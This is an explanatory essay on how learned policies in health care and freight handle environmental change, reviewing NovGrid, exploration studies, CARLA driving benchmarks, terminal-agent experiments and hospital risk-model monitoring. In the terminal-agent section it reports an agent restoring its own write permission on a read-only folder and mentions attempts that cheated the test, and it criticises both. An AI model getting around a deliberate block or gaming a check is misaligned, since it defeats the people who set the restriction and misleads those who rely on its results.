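# How deployed learned policies cope with real-world change in health care and freight

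## Why are hospitals and freight trucks given as reasons for adaptive AI?

Many automated systems make decisions in sequence, and each decision affects what the system faces next. A drug pump alters the condition of a patient it will treat again a minute later, and a truck that changes lanes meets different traffic. A policy is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does next. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have a computer derive it from data, and a policy derived from data is called a learned policy. A learned controller is a system that acts on the world through a learned policy. Hospitals also use models that only advise. These models calculate a risk and display it to a nurse or doctor, who decides what to do.

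Developers usually train a model, test it, fix its parameters and put it into service as a frozen model, while the hospital or the road around it keeps changing. *NovGrid* (Balloch, Lin and colleagues, 2022) names health care and freight driving as two settings where learning systems have to respond to changes that their training did not cover. The paper's purpose is to give researchers a simulated world of rooms, doors and keys for testing such responses, and it mentions hospitals and trucks in only one sentence. The reasoning in that sentence is worth examining because the case for adaptive systems usually begins this way.

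### The assumption that the rules stay fixed

The standard mathematical model of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process. Balloch (2024) writes it as M = ⟨S, A, R, P⟩ in the doctoral dissertation *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*. S is the set of possible states of the environment, and A is the set of actions available to the system. The reward function R scores each state and action with a number. The transition function P gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward, searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

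A hypothetical hospital controller adjusts the drip rate of a drug that raises blood pressure. Its state is the patient's blood pressure, heart rate and current drip rate. Its actions are to raise, lower or maintain the drip rate, and its reward is the time the patient's pressure spends in the target range. P describes how the pressure responds to a change in the drip rate. For a freight truck, the state might be its speed, its position in the lane and the gap to the vehicle ahead. The actions are steering, throttle and brake, and the reward is progress without a collision. P then includes the stopping distance of a loaded trailer.

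The model assumes that R and P do not change over time, a property called stationarity. Blood pressure can still fall and traffic can still thicken, but these are changes of state, which a well-trained policy should handle. The assumption fails when the same action in the same state begins to have different results. If the hospital pharmacy starts to stock the drug at double strength, for example, one step up in the drip rate raises the dose by twice as much.

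Much depends on what the system can observe. If the pump can read the label on the bag, drug strength becomes part of the state, and a stronger bag is one more situation to train for. If it can't, the rules seem to have changed for no reason. In *Towards a Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues represent what the system can observe with a "perceptual operator", a function that turns the state of the world into what the system receives. Two worlds that differ only in something the operator leaves out produce identical readings, at least until the system acts and the results diverge.

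### Novelty and dataset shift

In his dissertation, Balloch defines a novelty as "a sudden, unanticipatable, previously unseen change in an interactive environment". Formally, one decision process, M, changes to another, M′. The NovGrid paper restricts novelties to changes in how the world works, with the form of the observations, the set of actions and the goal all unchanged. A double-strength drug bag fits this description. A hospital's new target for blood pressure does not, because the goal has changed, and neither does a patient population that grows older over ten years, because that change is not sudden.

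For predictive models, the more common term is dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. There are several kinds, which harm predictions in different ways. Suppose a frozen model estimates the chance that a ward patient will deteriorate, where x is the patient's readings and y is the outcome.

- The inputs can change: the hospital opens a ward for the elderly, so p(x) shifts, but a patient with given readings runs the same risk as before. The model stays accurate if its training covered enough elderly patients.
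- The outcome rate can change: in a bad influenza season more patients deteriorate, so p(y) rises, while those who deteriorate look much as they always did. The model's estimates come out too low, though it may still rank patients in the right order.
- The relation between the two can change: a new treatment protects patients whose readings used to signal danger, so p(y|x) itself is different. Here the very link that the model learned has gone out of date.

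Balloch and colleagues count a shift in the distribution of inputs as one kind of novelty, along with changes in how the world works and in the effects of the system's actions. Dataset shift only partly overlaps with novelty in this sense, because it can happen gradually over years and can degrade a model that never takes actions.

A system can cope with either kind of change through robustness, which means continuing to perform acceptably with the same policy, or through adaptation, which means altering the policy to perform better in the changed environment. The phrase "adaptive AI" doesn't distinguish between a system that revises its own policy while it works and one whose developers retrain it elsewhere and install the new version. These approaches carry very different risks, and the fact that the world changes is not a reason to prefer either.

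### What the job figures can support

The NovGrid paper argues that learning methods assume the environment is the same in training and in use, but in most real cases nobody can guarantee that an environment will always work the same way. It concludes that systems in health care and freight driving will encounter novelty, and that researchers need to measure how well different systems respond. Balloch and colleagues justify the choice of health care with a US Bureau of Labor Statistics projection that the industry would have the greatest labour demand of the coming decade, and the choice of freight with its place in the modern supply chain.

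The premise about guarantees is true but very weak, since an environment that changed once in thirty years would satisfy it. In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) had earlier made the bolder claim that all systems in the field will inevitably meet situations where their expertise is incomplete or wrong. The claim still leaves open whether that will take a week or a decade. Langley counted self-driving vehicles among the natural subjects for research, although his main example is an invented underwater vehicle that strays from familiar coastal water towards a volcanic vent.

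The employment figure has held up. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026), private health care and social assistance will add over 2.2 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, about 37 per cent of all new jobs in the United States. The sector is projected to grow by 9.5 per cent, compared with 3.5 per cent for total employment. Only utilities are projected to grow faster, at 9.8 per cent, but that sector is so small that it would add only 58,800 jobs.

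Freight does not stand out for job growth in the same way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and social assistance most new jobs* (2026) projects that transportation and warehousing will gain 207,300 jobs, or 3.1 per cent, a little less than the economy as a whole. For drivers, an older edition of the Bureau's *Heavy and Tractor-trailer Truck Drivers*, covering 2022 to 2032, projected growth of 4 per cent, or 89,300 jobs, and about 241,200 openings a year, many of them to replace people who retire or change occupation. Growth therefore accounts for less than 4 per cent of the roughly 2.4 million openings over the ten years.

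Numbers like these do explain why companies want automation. *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025), a leaflet from the driverless-truck developer Torc, cites projected openings for drivers and annual turnover above 70 per cent as part of its case that the technology will help the industry. Torc has an interest in choosing such figures, but they support the limited conclusion that employers who must keep hiring are a market for a machine that does the work.

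The health care figure should be read cautiously, even as a guide to where automation is wanted. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports from the same projections that the country will add 847,300 jobs for home health and personal care aides. These aides help people wash, dress and eat in their own homes, which is very different work from setting a drip in intensive care. The projection also does not measure a shortage. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes full employment in the target year and links the supply of labour to demand, so its method cannot produce an overall shortage or surplus. Although the projection is used as evidence of a changing world, the agency assumes that the future will behave comparably to the past, and warns that its methods would probably fail if technology advanced much faster than it has historically.

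The more basic problem is that the number of jobs in a sector has no bearing on P. Sectors of any size can have surroundings that hardly change or procedures that change every week. The size of the health care workforce and the importance of freight show that failure would matter, but not how often the environment changes or whether a system that adapts would do better than one built to tolerate the change.

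### When a change calls for adaptation

A frozen policy can perform just as well after a real change in its environment. Boult and colleagues found this in CartPole, a simple simulation in which a system keeps a pole upright on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Before each push, their hand-engineered controller simulated both options, using fixed values for gravity, pole length and the other physical quantities, and chose the push that would leave the pole closer to upright. When the researchers changed gravity or the pole length without updating the controller's values, it balanced the pole just as well, although every one of its simulations was now wrong. When they applied a constant sideways force to the cart, the controller did worse, and its performance fell further as the force increased.

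Stronger gravity makes the pole fall faster, but a pole that leans left still needs a push to the left. A sideways force changes which push is right. Boult and colleagues therefore separate dissimilarity, which is how far the new world departs from the old, from regret, which is how much worse the chosen action is than the best one available. In hospitals and on roads too, a case for adaptation needs evidence of regret, and evidence of even a large change in the world is not enough. CartPole is a toy problem with two actions, so it doesn't show that frozen policies generally survive change, but it does show that the environment can change without making a new policy necessary.

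Completing that argument for a given hospital or freight route would take three more quantities: how often harmful changes occur (*f* times a year), the loss a wrong policy causes each day (*c*), and how long staff need to notice and repair the problem (*d* days). A frozen policy then loses about *f* × *c* × *d* each year. If a system that revises itself needs only *a* days, it saves *f* × *c* × (*d* − *a*), and adaptation is worthwhile when this exceeds the losses from mistakes that learning on the job introduces. With two changes a year and thirty days for each repair, a ward would run on a wrong model for sixty days a year, which is a serious argument for faster adaptation. If an engineer can restore the model in an afternoon, faster adaptation would save almost nothing.

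The sum assumes that cost builds up evenly from day to day, but for a heavy truck it may all come in the first few seconds. A truck that meets an unfamiliar obstacle at motorway speed has no time to learn how to avoid a crash. Adaptation can help the next truck, or the same one next week, but avoiding a crash on the first encounter depends on robustness or the ability to stop. Langley, who favours systems that revise their own expertise, concedes that reinforcement learning is impractical in physical settings where no simulation is available, because it needs millions of repeated runs.

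### Longer, shorter, different

The NovGrid paper also sorts novelties by what they do to the best solution of a task. A barrier novelty makes it longer: a door that took one key now takes two. A shortcut novelty makes it shorter, as when the door no longer needs a key. In a delta novelty the length stays the same but a different key opens the door. (The paper's definition has it that the best solutions are "the same" before and after, which its own example contradicts unless "the same" refers to length.)

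Suppose a learned routing policy sends a truck from a depot to a port. If a bridge on the usual road closes and the best remaining route takes forty minutes longer, the change is a barrier. A new bypass would be a shortcut. If the port moves its freight entrance from the north side to the south, and both entrances are equally far from the depot, the change is a delta, and the old policy still sends the truck to the north entrance, which is now locked.

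All of these can happen with the blood-pressure drip too. If the pharmacy switches to a weaker solution and the pump is already near its maximum rate, the controller needs more steps to bring the patient into range, so the change is a barrier. A faster-acting drug offers a shortcut. If the bags instead come at double strength, the right treatment takes the same number of steps at half the rate. This is a delta novelty, in which the best solution is no longer and no shorter than before. It is the most dangerous of the hospital examples because the old policy now delivers a double dose.

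So the classes describe the geometry of a task, not the harm a change can do, but they are useful because they differ in how a frozen policy would detect a change. A closed bridge or a locked gate is obvious at once because it blocks the usual route, while a new shortcut can go unnoticed. As Balloch and colleagues point out, a system that stops exploring may keep fetching a key for a door that no longer needs one. Similarly, to discover a new bypass, some truck must at some point try a road that looks worse than the usual one. That might cost a freight company little, but a hospital that let its controller try doses that look worse than the usual ones, in the hope of finding something better, would be experimenting on its patients.

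### Adapt in service, or train broadly and stay within bounds

Balloch makes the fullest case for adaptation. He begins with the brittleness of frozen policies. AlphaStar, a learned system for the strategy game StarCraft, had played human opponents only a handful of times when a professional known as MaNa found a strategy it could not counter. Researchers found a way to beat KataGo, a learned Go program, in 14 games out of 15. Neither program learned from its defeats, because their developers had designed them to learn only during training.

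Balloch grants that robustness is one attractively simple remedy, since training a system on more variety makes it less sensitive to change in general, including some changes it never saw. But he objects that in a complex environment, making adaptation unnecessary may take more data, time and computing power than is feasible. Adaptation, he argues, does not depend on the type of change, so nobody has to list the possibilities in advance. It also fits the policy to the world as it is now, whereas a robust policy has to work in many possible worlds at once.

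Balloch sees great potential in adapting learned systems but finds it very challenging in practice and inefficient in its use of data. The simplest method is to retrain the model offline after its performance has dropped, as operators of recommendation systems do. Someone must decide how large a drop should trigger retraining, and some systems, such as robots, cannot always go offline. Offline retraining also needs data from the changed environment, so the system has already been working badly there while collecting them. Learning in service avoids the interruption but risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses earlier abilities when it trains on new data. This loss can be unsafe if the system is acting on the world at the time.

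His complaint about data collection also applies to a system that learns in service, which works badly in the changed environment until it has learned enough. The two approaches differ in how long this period lasts, and the size of that difference depends on the method, the task and the people standing by. Adaptation does not require a list of possible changes, but the system must survive enough of its own errors to learn from them, as it always does in a board game.

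The rival approach accepts Balloch's point that no training can cover everything, and so limits where the system operates. Developers restrict it to conditions they can describe, train it on as much variety as they can produce within those limits, and have it stop or call for help outside them. In automated driving, the formal version of such limits is the operational design domain, the roads, weather, times and other conditions in which a vehicle has approval to drive itself. Restriction reduces the training required, since a policy for one motorway in dry weather needs far less variety than a policy for every road. It also means that the policy in service is the one that somebody tested, and that it is the same in every truck or on every ward. This matters a great deal to regulators and hospital boards, and a system that rewrites itself cannot assure them of it.

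Restricting a system to a permitted range of conditions has weaknesses. The system, or somebody watching it, must notice when conditions leave that range, which can be hard when no sensor detects the change, as with the double-strength drug bag. Conditions can also change well within the range. For example, a truck may be on an approved motorway in dry weather after a road crew has moved the lanes overnight. Stopping may be unsafe too. A truck can often pull over, but a patient whose blood pressure depends on a drug cannot go without it while the controller waits for an engineer.

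Balloch himself accepts that a system can be both robust and adaptable. The disagreement is about how well people can foresee change. If they can anticipate most of the changes that matter within a restricted domain, broad training and a safe way to stop should handle most of them. If damaging changes keep appearing within that domain faster than people can repair the policy, there is a strong case for letting it learn while in use. Records of what happens to systems in use could show which is true, but employment projections can't.

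### Four responses to change

In such records, a system that meets changed conditions does one of four things, or several of them in turn.

When conditions change, a learned policy may carry on unchanged, as a frozen model does by default. This is called robustness if performance stays acceptable and silent failure if performance falls and nobody notices, and the two can look the same from the outside for weeks. The policy may also restrict itself or stop. In fog, a truck may slow down, pull over or stay parked, and a pump may return to a fixed rate that a doctor set earlier. Or the policy may hand over to a person, which works only if that person is available, understands the situation and has enough time. Engineers call stopping or handing over a fallback when the system does it because it cannot continue safely.

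The remaining response is to adapt, and it matters who makes the change and when. If a hospital's engineers retrain a risk model every three months, the hospital's process is adaptive, but the model itself stays fixed between updates, however much the ward changes.

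## What do trained policies do in experiments when the world changes?

In a simulation, researchers can run a policy, change one thing about its world and run it again with the same goal. Nobody can do this on a ward or a motorway, where several things change at once and the old conditions never return for comparison. Simulated experiments therefore show most clearly what a learned policy does after a change and how long it takes to recover, if it recovers at all. A little mathematics shows why even a slight change can matter.

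### The most that a small change can cost

Because each step determines where the next one starts, the slight losses of a frozen policy can add up over a long task.

The value V(s) of a policy is its expected return when it starts in state s. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, V(s) is at most 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1 − γ). This maximum is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99, so a policy has to account for rewards further in the future when γ is closer to 1.

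Suppose the transition function changes from P to P′ while the policy and rewards stay the same. For a given state and action, the total-variation distance between P and P′ is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. Let ε be the largest such distance over all states and actions. If ε = 0.01, the probability of any outcome of a single step changes by at most one percentage point.

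The old value satisfies the Bellman equation, V(s) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′|s, a) V(s′), where a is the action that the policy chooses and the sum runs over every possible next state s′. The new value, V′, satisfies the same equation with P′ in place of P. When one equation is subtracted from the other, the rewards cancel:

V(s) − V′(s) = γ Σ P(s′|s, a) [V(s′) − V′(s′)] + γ Σ [P(s′|s, a) − P′(s′|s, a)] V′(s′)

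Let D be the largest gap between V and V′ in any state. The first term on the right is γ times an average of such gaps, so its size is at most γD. In the second term, the change moves at most ε of the probability from some states to others, and the values of two states can differ by at most 1/(1 − γ), so the size of this term is at most γε/(1 − γ). Hence D ≤ γD + γε/(1 − γ), and solving for D gives the bound:

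|V − V′| ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

For ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 out of a possible 10. For the same ε and γ = 0.99, it is 99 out of a possible 100, so over the longer horizon the bound guarantees almost nothing, even though the change in the world is just as small.

A simple example comes close enough to be worrying. A machine earns a reward of 1 at every step as long as it works, and after the change it has a 1 in 100 chance at each step of breaking down for good. At γ = 0.9 its value falls from 10 to about 9.2, but at γ = 0.99 it falls from 100 to about 50. (The bound of 99 is looser than it needs to be, because it goes on adding losses after the machine has already failed. A more careful sum gives a limit of about 50, which this example reaches.)

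The actual loss may be smaller than the bound, because the change may affect only states that the policy never visits or may leave the best action the same, as the stronger gravity does in CartPole. The bound can also be useless for a change that most people would call small. If one door in a building stops accepting its old key, the chance that the key opens it goes from 1 to 0, so ε = 1 and the bound exceeds the highest possible value. The loss then has to be measured by experiment.

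### One door, two keys

NovGrid is software designed for experiments of this kind. It adds a layer around MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which a learned controller moves from square to square, picks up keys, opens doors, avoids lava and earns a reward for reaching a goal. The researcher chooses the episode, or attempt, at which the world changes. The software builds the ordinary grid at the start of each episode until then, and the altered grid from then on. The controller gets no warning, so it can discover the change only by encountering it.

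Balloch and colleagues supply eleven ready-made changes. Some affect objects, such as moving the goal or making a door require two keys. Others affect the controller's actions. For example, it may have to issue the pick-up command twice or move more slowly while carrying something, or its commands may sometimes fail.

They measure the response in four ways. Adaptive efficiency is the number of steps the controller needs to settle on a good policy again, and asymptotic performance is the score it finally settles at. One-shot performance is its score after a single episode in the changed world. The fourth measure, resilience, has two definitions. In the original paper, it is how much the old policy, before any further learning, outscores a random one in the changed world, so higher is better. Balloch redefined it in his dissertation as the drop from the policy's best score before the change,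 so lower is better.

For a baseline, the team put a controller in a six-by-six grid with one door and two keys. The controller learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning that adjusts a neural network in small updates to favour actions that earned more reward than expected. After 500,000 steps, or just under 2,000 episodes, the first key stopped working and the second began to open the door.

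After the change, the old policy's score fell to only 0.0531 above that of a random policy, which never reached the goal. The maximum score was about 1. After one episode and one update, the old policy scored 0.22. Its score levelled off after about 300,000 more steps at 0.8, below its level before the change.

The controller adapted through continued learning alone, but it took three-fifths as many steps as its original training. At the earlier average of about 250 steps per episode, this is roughly 1,200 attempts to get through one door. The result comes from one type of learner and one change, and Balloch and colleagues present it as a baseline for better methods to beat.

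### Does a more curious learner recover faster?

One method that might work better is exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. A controller that never tries the second key cannot learn that it works. *Is Exploration All You Need?* (2024), which Balloch later made into a chapter of his dissertation, compares plain PPO with ten variants that add some form of exploration.

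Among the variants, NoisyNets adds random noise to the neural network's weights so that its choices vary. RE3 adds a bonus reward for visiting a wide range of states. ICM adds a bonus when the controller fails to predict the effects of its own actions. DIAYN trains a set of skills that lead to recognisably different states.

Each algorithm trained for 1 million to 20 million steps, depending on the task, before the task changed in one of five ways. Four of the changes were in grid worlds, and the fifth doubled the thigh length of a simulated two-legged walker from 15 to 30 centimetres. The table gives the average number of steps, in millions, that four of the algorithms needed to reach 95 per cent of their best performance after the change. The figure in brackets is the share of runs that reached that level.

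| Change | Plain PPO | NoisyNets | RE3 | ICM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different key opens the door (delta) | 1.50 (100%) | 0.97 (89%) | 1.21 (100%) | 1.57 (89%) |
| Deadly lava becomes safe (shortcut) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.08 (71%) | 0.02 (100%) | 0.02 (88%) |
| Safe lava becomes deadly (barrier) | 2.56 (60%) | 0.96 (80%) | 0.90 (20%) | 7.58 (30%) |
| Harmless walls become deadly lava (barrier) | 0.65 (100%) | 0.59 (100%) | 0.41 (100%) | 0.77 (100%) |
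| Walker's thighs double in length (delta) | 3.40 (100%) | 1.69 (100%) | 4.32 (100%) | 4.18 (100%) |

Balloch concludes that randomness, as in NoisyNets, and deliberate variety, as in RE3, help most consistently. NoisyNets looks good in two tests, needing about two-thirds as many steps as plain PPO with the door and about half as many with the walker. The case for RE3 is weaker. It was slower than plain PPO with the longer thighs. When safe lava became deadly, it seemingly set the record at 0.90 million steps, but that figure excludes the four in five runs that never adapted. A second measure includes the failed runs and averages the final score on the old task with the scores earned while adapting. RE3 scored 0.68 on this measure for the deadly lava, compared with 0.74 for plain PPO and 0.84 for NoisyNets.

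In the shortcut row, six of the eleven algorithms took exactly 20,500 steps, with no variation between runs. This was probably the first time they were measured, and they counted as adapted at once because the old route around the lava still worked and earned nearly the maximum score. One of the six, ICM, often failed to find the new route across the lava. Balloch suggests that nothing prompted such algorithms to look for it because their performance had not dropped.

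The most striking results came when the lava turned deadly. Plain PPO had learned the original task, essentially running straight for the goal, in about 71,000 steps. It then needed 36 times as many to learn to avoid the lava, and 40 per cent of its runs never did. ICM needed about 125 times as many steps as it had for the original task. *Is Exploration All You Need?* attributes this to overfitting and says that a network that has learned to ignore its surroundings is a worse starting point than one that has learned much less.

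The study also proposes that, in the grid worlds, algorithms that learn the first task slowly generally adapt to the second one faster. Its own figures for the door don't support this very well. REVD, another method that rewards variety, was among the quickest to learn the original task and still adapted faster than plain PPO. The samples are also small (the reported frequencies look like fractions of ten runs or fewer), and the spread between runs is often as large as the difference between algorithms.

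Exploration seems to speed up recovery by a factor of about two in favourable cases, but recovery still takes hundreds of thousands of steps. Faster recovery may need a different kind of learner, such as Balloch's WorldCloner, which trains in a learned model of the changed world.

### Drivers trained without roundabouts

*Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Filos, Tigas and colleagues, 2020) tests policies in CARLA, a driving simulator that, unlike grid worlds, has traffic, cameras and momentum. Its benchmark, CARNOVEL, is now six years old, and its success rates reflect the methods of that time. It remains useful because it compares, on the same roads, a frozen policy, a more cautious frozen policy and one that requests help.

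Each controller learned to imitate a hand-engineered autopilot from recordings of it driving around one simulated town. The researchers then tested the controllers on road features that the town lacked, including roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles. A trip counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without an accident or a traffic violation.

Two of the methods, Learning by Cheating and the Deep Imitative Model, had previously scored almost 100 per cent when they trained in this town and drove in a second one. On CARNOVEL's roundabouts, they succeeded in 8 and 20 per cent of trips respectively. The second town's roads were evidently very similar to those of the first.

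Learning by Cheating failed even with perfect information about the scene, so poor perception does not explain the failures. The method first trains a teacher to drive with direct access to the simulator's exact record of every object, then trains a student with only a camera to copy the teacher. When Filos and colleagues tested the teacher as well, it completed none of the roundabout trips, 5 per cent of those with hills and 3 per cent of those with unusual turns. It had not learned how to drive around a roundabout.

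The researchers' own method, robust imitative planning, keeps the policy frozen and makes it more cautious. It trains several copies of a model on different samples of the recordings. Each copy scores a proposed path by how likely the expert would be to drive it. The copies give similar scores on familiar roads but different scores on strange ones, where the recordings don't determine what the expert would do. In one version, the planner takes the lowest score each path gets from any copy and picks the path for which that score is highest. It thus avoids a path that one copy scores very high and another very low.

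This pessimistic version succeeded in 87 per cent of trips with unusual turns, 88 per cent with hills and 42 per cent with roundabouts. The Deep Imitative Model, which uses a single copy, succeeded in 74, 70 and 20 per cent. A version that averaged the copies' scores did about as well as the pessimistic one. A third version, which used the most optimistic score from the same set of copies, succeeded in only 6 per cent of trips with roundabouts. The gain therefore came from how the planner combined the scores, not from having several copies alone.

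Disagreement between the copies also gave some useful warning of crashes, whereas the single model's confidence did not. For each method, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and measured the method's uncertainty four seconds before the crash.

Even so, the cautious planner failed in more than half of the roundabout trips. The researchers added a version that hands over to an expert when disagreement passes a set threshold. The expert supplies the right path, the car follows it, and the system updates its models with the new example. On the hardest scenes, the success rate rose with the number of these demonstrations.

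The updating worked under favourable conditions, because the expert was again the CARLA autopilot, which is always available and responds at once. A human driver needs several seconds to look up, understand a roundabout and take the wheel. Filos and colleagues also acknowledge that the updating is prone to catastrophic forgetting and needs many examples, and they did not try to solve either problem. They tested their planner on real driving only through recordings from Boston and Singapore, where its predicted paths were closer to the true ones than those of rival methods. Those recordings contained no controlled change, so they provide little evidence of how the planner would behave after one.

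### Language models at a terminal

The learned controllers described so far were each trained on one narrow task. A large language model is trained on a wide range of text and might cope better with a surprise. In September 2026, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues tested this in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, using terminal agents, which are language models that carry out computing tasks by typing commands and reading the results.

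Their method, AGNI, first has a language model, GPT-5.5, attempt each task eight times, and keeps the task only if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reviews the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them, such as that a certain folder would accept new files. It proposes a change that makes one of these assumptions false and builds the altered environment. The instructions and the test for success stay the same, and the agent under test gets no advance notice of the change.

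An altered task is kept only if the original reference solution fails on it, a revised reference solution succeeds, and GPT-5.5 solves it at least once in eight fresh attempts. A further review removes cases in which an attempt cheated the test or succeeded without responding to the change. Each remaining pair has an ordinary task and an altered one that differ in a single condition, and both are known to be solvable.

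Singh and colleagues ran seven language models on 345 such pairs from three collections of terminal tasks, with five attempts at each task. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded before and after the change. The figure in brackets is the share of earlier successes that each model lost.

| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 (23% lost) | 93.2 → 71.7 (23% lost) | 88.8 → 79.7 (10% lost) |
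| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 (34% lost) | 65.0 → 39.5 (39% lost) | 75.9 → 46.6 (39% lost) |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 (19% lost) | 83.6 → 58.3 (30% lost) | 73.8 → 61.4 (17% lost) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 (17% lost) | 70.2 → 49.3 (30% lost) | 66.0 → 54.0 (18% lost) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 (63% lost) | 52.7 → 17.6 (67% lost) | 28.0 → 13.3 (53% lost) |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 (51% lost) | 48.3 → 16.6 (66% lost) | 40.0 → 16.6 (59% lost) |
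| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 (63% lost) | 32.4 → 10.3 (68% lost) | 21.1 → 6.9 (67% lost) |

Every model succeeded less often on every collection after the change, but the size of the drop varied widely. On Endless Terminals, DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about a sixth of its successes and Mistral-Large-3 lost nearly two-thirds. Performance on the ordinary tasks did not reliably predict performance after the change. GPT-5.4-mini beat DeepSeek-V4-Flash by five points before the change and trailed it by twelve afterwards.

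The figures for GPT-5.5 need some caution because the same model built the altered tasks and had to be able to solve them. The other models at least met the same obstacles. Between 91 and 99 per cent of attempts ran into the altered component, and attempts rarely succeeded by going around it.

To find out where the Endless Terminals attempts went wrong, the researchers had GPT-5.5 label each turn for whether the agent had recognised that something was different, diagnosed the cause and revised its plan. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised the change about equally often, in 81 and 80 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5 diagnosed the cause in 79 per cent of attempts and revised its plan in 78 per cent, compared with 55 and 47 per cent for Grok-4.20. The weaker models more often repeated a command that had already failed. GPT-5.5 was labelling its own attempts as well as those of other models, but its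 labels agree with the success rates, which came from fixed test scripts.

Telling the agents about the change in advance recovered 72 per cent of the lost performance on average. The rest was lost because the agents had difficulty acting well even when they knew about the change. More time to reason helped some models but not others. GPT-5.4-mini rose from 42 per cent on altered tasks at its low reasoning setting to 62 per cent at its high one, while Kimi-2.6 did best at a medium setting.

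Singh and colleagues call this behaviour adaptation, but none of the seven models learned during the test, because their parameters stayed fixed. An agent changed its plan because the error messages were added to its input. In the terms used for pumps and trucks, this is robustness. A frozen model can therefore revise its plan in the middle of a task if its input includes its recent failures and its training has taught it how to respond to them.

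Training can teach this up to a point. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, further on ordinary terminal tasks. Its success on unaltered Endless Terminals tasks rose from 36 to 57 per cent, but on altered ones it rose only from 7 to 11 per cent. When half of the training tasks were altered versions of the other half, success reached 60 per cent on unaltered tasks and 29 per cent on altered ones. Requiring the model to name the purpose of each action, such as inspecting or diagnosing, in both training and testing raised success on altered tasks to 38 per cent. Including altered tasks in training helped far more than training on ordinary tasks alone, which favours the strategy of training broadly. The benefit was much smaller on TB-Lite, where success on altered tasks rose from 3 to 5 per cent.

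### From the test bench to wards and motorways

In these experiments, a good score under training conditions was a poor guide to performance after a change, both for policies that drove a car around a simulated town and for those that typed commands. A developer who offers only such a score for a dosing system or a truck has therefore not shown that it will be safe when conditions change. The comparisons also suggest testing more than whether a policy can detect a change. CARNOVEL's teacher failed even with perfect sight, and Grok-4.20 often noticed a change without working out its cause, so better sensors or alarms would not have been enough for either.

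The recovery times transfer badly because trial and error in a simulation is fast and does almost no harm. If each of the 300,000 steps in the NovGrid baseline were one adjustment of a drip, made once a minute, recovery would take 208 days of continuous treatment. Hitting lava in a grid world ends the episode, but the controller only goes back to the start. Terminal agents recover within a few extra commands, but a terminal usually prints an error message when something fails. There is no such message when a pump delivers a drug at double strength, and the first sign may be a change in the patient's blood pressure, which has many other possible causes.

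It is also hard to decide what counts as success. In one example from Singh and colleagues, a folder has become read-only, and the agent can recover by restoring its own write permission. This is resourceful on a test computer, but in a hospital a pharmacist may have blocked the usual action on purpose, and a controller that found a way around the block would be dangerous. Singh and colleagues reject attempts that cheat the test, but they say their evaluation does not establish that an agent's behaviour is safe.

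These experiments can estimate the damage from a harmful change once it has happened, but not how often such drops in performance would occur in service. AGNI keeps a change only if it defeats the original solution, and NovGrid uses changes chosen to be interesting. The frequency *f* in the case for adaptation therefore has to be measured on real hospital wards and roads.

Most of the changes in these experiments are also sudden, single and permanent. Balloch says that NovGrid does not model gradual drift. It also does not model changes in the behaviour of other agents, which he considers one of the most common sources of novelty. Both are common on wards and motorways, where sensors gradually wear, and nurses and other drivers change what they do once a machine is working beside them.

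## What changes in a hospital, and what happens to models in use there?

Sepsis alerts, suicide-risk scores and software that reads mammograms are learned models used only for advice. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022) note in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* that health care still relies mainly on frozen models.

A change in the hospital can damage a risk model's discrimination or its calibration. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who will have an outcome above those who will not. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the observed frequency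 of the outcome. Of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20 per cent, about 20 should have the outcome. If a fault halved every predicted risk, the ranking, and so the AUROC, would stay the same, but a ward that acts on predicted risks above 20 per cent would miss every patient whose real risk was between 20 and 40 per cent.

### Fewer sick patients, more false alarms

A change in the mix of patients can lower the share of a model's alerts that are true, even if the model works as before. Suppose a model raises an alert for 80 per cent of patients who have a condition (its sensitivity) and raises none for 90 per cent of patients who do not (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients have the condition, the model raises 80 true alerts and 90 false ones, so 47 per cent of its alerts are true. If only 50 have it, the model raises 40 true alerts and 95 false ones, and the share falls to 30 per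 cent.

In general, with sensitivity Se, specificity Sp and prevalence p, the share of alerts that are true (the positive predictive value) is:

Se × p / [Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)]

The AUROC does not depend on p, so a hospital that monitors only the AUROC would not notice that its nurses were answering more and more false alarms.

Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee caused a change of this kind itself when it began applying a learned model to a much broader population. The model estimates, when a patient arrives, the risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. Davis and her co-authors used the scores it calculated in live use from December 2019 to January 2022. In the first year, staff had to screen a median of 19 flagged patients to find one true case. In February 2021 the figure jumped to 136 because of the broader population, but among the original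 kind of patient it was 22.

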